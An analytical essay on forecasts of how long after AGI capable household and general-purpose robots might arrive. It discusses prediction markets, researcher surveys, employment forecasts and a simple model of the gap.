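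It isn't clear how capable a "reliable and general" household robot would be. A market with almost the same title, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, requires a robot to do at least five types of chore, such as laundry and cooking, as well as most people. The robot may take up to five times as long as a person but must not fail more than 5% of the time. Figure's robots failed 44% of their attempts at much simpler chores in unfamiliar homes. In July 2025, traders gave such a robot a 52% chance of existing before 2030, which is more optimistic than the Metaculus median of August 2032.

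Benjie Holson told Scientific American that his revised estimate for home robots is at least six years. That means about 2032 at the earliest, which fits the Metaculus date better. Brooks is more cautious and only hopes for dexterous hands by 2040.

Forecasters expect a household robot nine years before a robot that can change a nappy. The exact figure means little with so few forecasters, but the order is plausible because a robot could clean a house and cook dinner years before any parent would trust it with a baby.

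Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in November 2025 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). But robots at about that price are already on sale, and a robot that can learn some tasks from video may not do them reliably.

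### Why subtracting the medians doesn't work

Subtracting the forecast date for AGI from the date for robots is an unreliable way to estimate the expected gap, because the forecasts can use different criteria. On Metaculus, the median date for furniture-building robots is a year before the one for general AI, but one question requires a product on sale and the other a single demonstration. In June, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had a median of 13 August 2030, two and a half years before general AI. By October the difference was about nine months, mostly because forecasts of AI had changed.

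Even perfect forecasts with well-matched definitions would have a mathematical problem. Suppose that a forecaster considers three futures equally likely.

| Future | AGI | Capable robots | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI comes early and robot bodies improve slowly | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| AGI quickly makes robots capable | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| AGI comes late, when robots are nearly ready | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

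The median gap is one year, because the gap is one year in two of the three futures. The median dates, 2032 for AGI and 2040 for robots, are eight years apart, but they come from different futures, and subtracting them ignores which dates occur in the same future. Subtracting the average dates does give the average gap, which is 4.7 years here (2035 for AGI and about 2039.7 for robots).

The same caution applies to Cotra's forecasts. On her blog, she expects AI to reach adequacy at AI research within about two years, parity in perhaps another two, and supremacy within a year after that. In her debate with Lee, she says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. This suggests she expects a gap of around five years or less between AI that surpasses human researchers and AI that no longer needs people for physical work, but she hasn't given that figure herself. During the gap,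 she says, AI would learn physical skills from far less data than it needs today, and companies would then have to install it in enough places and build enough robots.

A better method is to ask forecasters about the gap directly. Metaculus does this for superintelligence, which its users expect 28 months after weakly general AI, with the middle half of the forecast running from 8 to 117 months. Its users also give median forecasts for five years after AGI: 39.7% of Americans of working age or older will have a job, compared with about 60% today, and the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year.

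If AGI can do nearly all remote work, many people who still have jobs would presumably do physical work or work that customers want a person to do. Growth of 7.4% a year would double the economy in just under ten years, far more slowly than in Binder's model of robots that build robots. These answers suggest that forecasters don't expect robots to take over the physical economy within five years of AGI. But only 28 people answered the employment question and 35 the growth question, and slow adoption or regulation could lead to the same employment and growth even if robots were capable.

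### What AI researchers say

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the organisation AI Impacts, and their results show how much the wording of the question can matter. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

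An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. A difference of 69 years makes little sense if people understood both questions in the same way. The word "occupation" may make people picture all of a surgeon's or teacher's work, including the judgement and responsibility it requires, while "task" makes them picture something small. The people who answered about occupations had also estimated dates for specific jobs first, which may have led them to think about the hardest cases.

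Both questions include physical work, so the 69 years are not an estimate of how long people would keep an advantage in it. Both are also about what machines could do, not how long it would take to build the robots. The answers do suggest that the same group of experts will probably give a much earlier date for "AI that can do every task" than for machines replacing every plumber.

### Forecasts of jobs

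Employment forecasts give some evidence about the order. The first forecasts in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* predicted that employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI would fall by 17.2% by 2035, while employment in the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. Forecasters expected the largest losses among software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives, and growth among nurses and restaurant servers. They also expected trade schools and community colleges to award 26% more certificates.

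Some manual jobs, such as warehouse work, look less secure. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect robots to begin displacing more warehouse work by 2035, although it scores as safe on academic measures of exposure to AI because it is physical. The forecast fits the evidence on current abilities, since robots already work best in warehouses.

Opinions about construction are more divided. In Metaculus' *Construction Workers*, the forecaster Nathan Metzger sees a good chance that robots will be able to do all of these construction jobs by 2035. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which covers about 7 million manual workers, Rivière points out that replacing them would take "a lot of robots", however capable each one was.

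By October 2026, the overall forecast was that American employment would fall by 4% by 2035. That is hard to reconcile with the same platform's forecast that employment will drop by about a third within five years of AGI, for which the median forecast date is 2030. The forecasts differ partly because the 2035 one also covers futures in which AGI arrives late or never. Different people also answered the two questions, and many may not have compared the forecasts.

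### Could robots come first, or at the same time?

Robots could become widespread without AGI if companies trained them for one common job after another. The research group RethinkX expects humanoids to spread in roughly this way, taking over tasks as the robots become cheap and capable enough. A robot that stacks shelves doesn't need the broad knowledge of an AGI, and a few dozen skills might cover a large share of manual working hours.

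Lee concedes that very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after engineers had redesigned machines with bigger knobs. A fast rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him that his timeline was too long. Investors and governments may also put large sums into robots before AGI arrives. Metaculus users give a 60% chance that, before 2031, some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing.

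Robots might take over warehouses before AGI, but they are unlikely to do most manual jobs much before it. Repairing old equipment, building on uneven ground and caring for people all involve situations a robot wasn't trained for. To handle them, the robot would need to learn quickly and reason about unfamiliar problems. AI that could do this would probably be close to AGI already, unless its abilities were oddly limited to physical tasks.

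AGI and capable robots might arrive together if intelligence needs physical experience. Brooks argued in 1990 that an intelligent system has to be grounded in the physical world through its own sensors and movements, instead of working with symbols that people have chosen for it. If he was right, developers will have to solve much of robotics on the way to AGI, and the gap would mostly be the time it takes to build and install robots.

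Language models have weakened this argument by learning a great deal about the physical world from text and images, and by becoming good at programming and mathematics without a body. A version of the argument could still be true for the last few abilities that remote work requires, such as real-time control or judging from a video whether a structure will hold. AGI and capable robots would then arrive closer together, as Binder expects.

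Cotra's forecast also includes some progress in robotics before AGI. She says that her ten-year estimate depends on companies automating physical work and software at the same time, as they are already trying to do.

### Why a later AGI probably means a shorter gap

If robotics keeps improving before AGI arrives, a later AGI will have less left to do. Suppose that robots need another R years of progress at the ordinary pace, that AGI arrives after t years, and that it makes progress m times as fast from then on. The gap is

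(R − t)/m years.

With R = 20 and m = 4, an AGI that arrives in two years leaves 18 years of ordinary progress, so the gap is 18/4 = 4.5 years. If AGI arrives in ten years, the gap is 2.5 years, and if it takes 20 years, there is no gap. Each year of delay shortens the gap by three months but also makes capable robots arrive later, after 6.5 years in the first case and 12.5 in the second. Manual workers would therefore keep their advantage over robots for longer, though less of that time would come after AGI.

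The production lag would probably shrink too. If AGI arrived later, there would already be more robots in use, more gear factories and more repair technicians. Starting with ten times as many robots could save several years of growth. Some of the work needed for adoption would also be done. For example, ISO's safety standard for walking robots is due in 2028, so robot adoption would not have to wait for it if AGI arrived in 2035.

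A late AGI might shorten the gap by less if it was late because AI research as a whole had stalled, since robots rely on many of the same methods. If robotics moved at half its ordinary pace for ten years, it would have made only five years' worth of progress when AGI arrived. The gap would then be 3.75 years, still shorter than the 4.5 years if AGI arrived after two years. With these numbers, the gap would be longer after a ten-year wait than after a two-year wait only if robotics slowed to less than a fifth of its ordinary pace.

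The value of m could also depend on when AGI arrives. A later AGI would probably have more chips to run on and more laboratories to use, which would shorten the gap further. But if AGI came early because AI had become unusually good at improving itself, it might soon become much better at robotics research than any human team. The gap could then be shorter than the formula suggests, though people would still have to build the first robots with existing factories.
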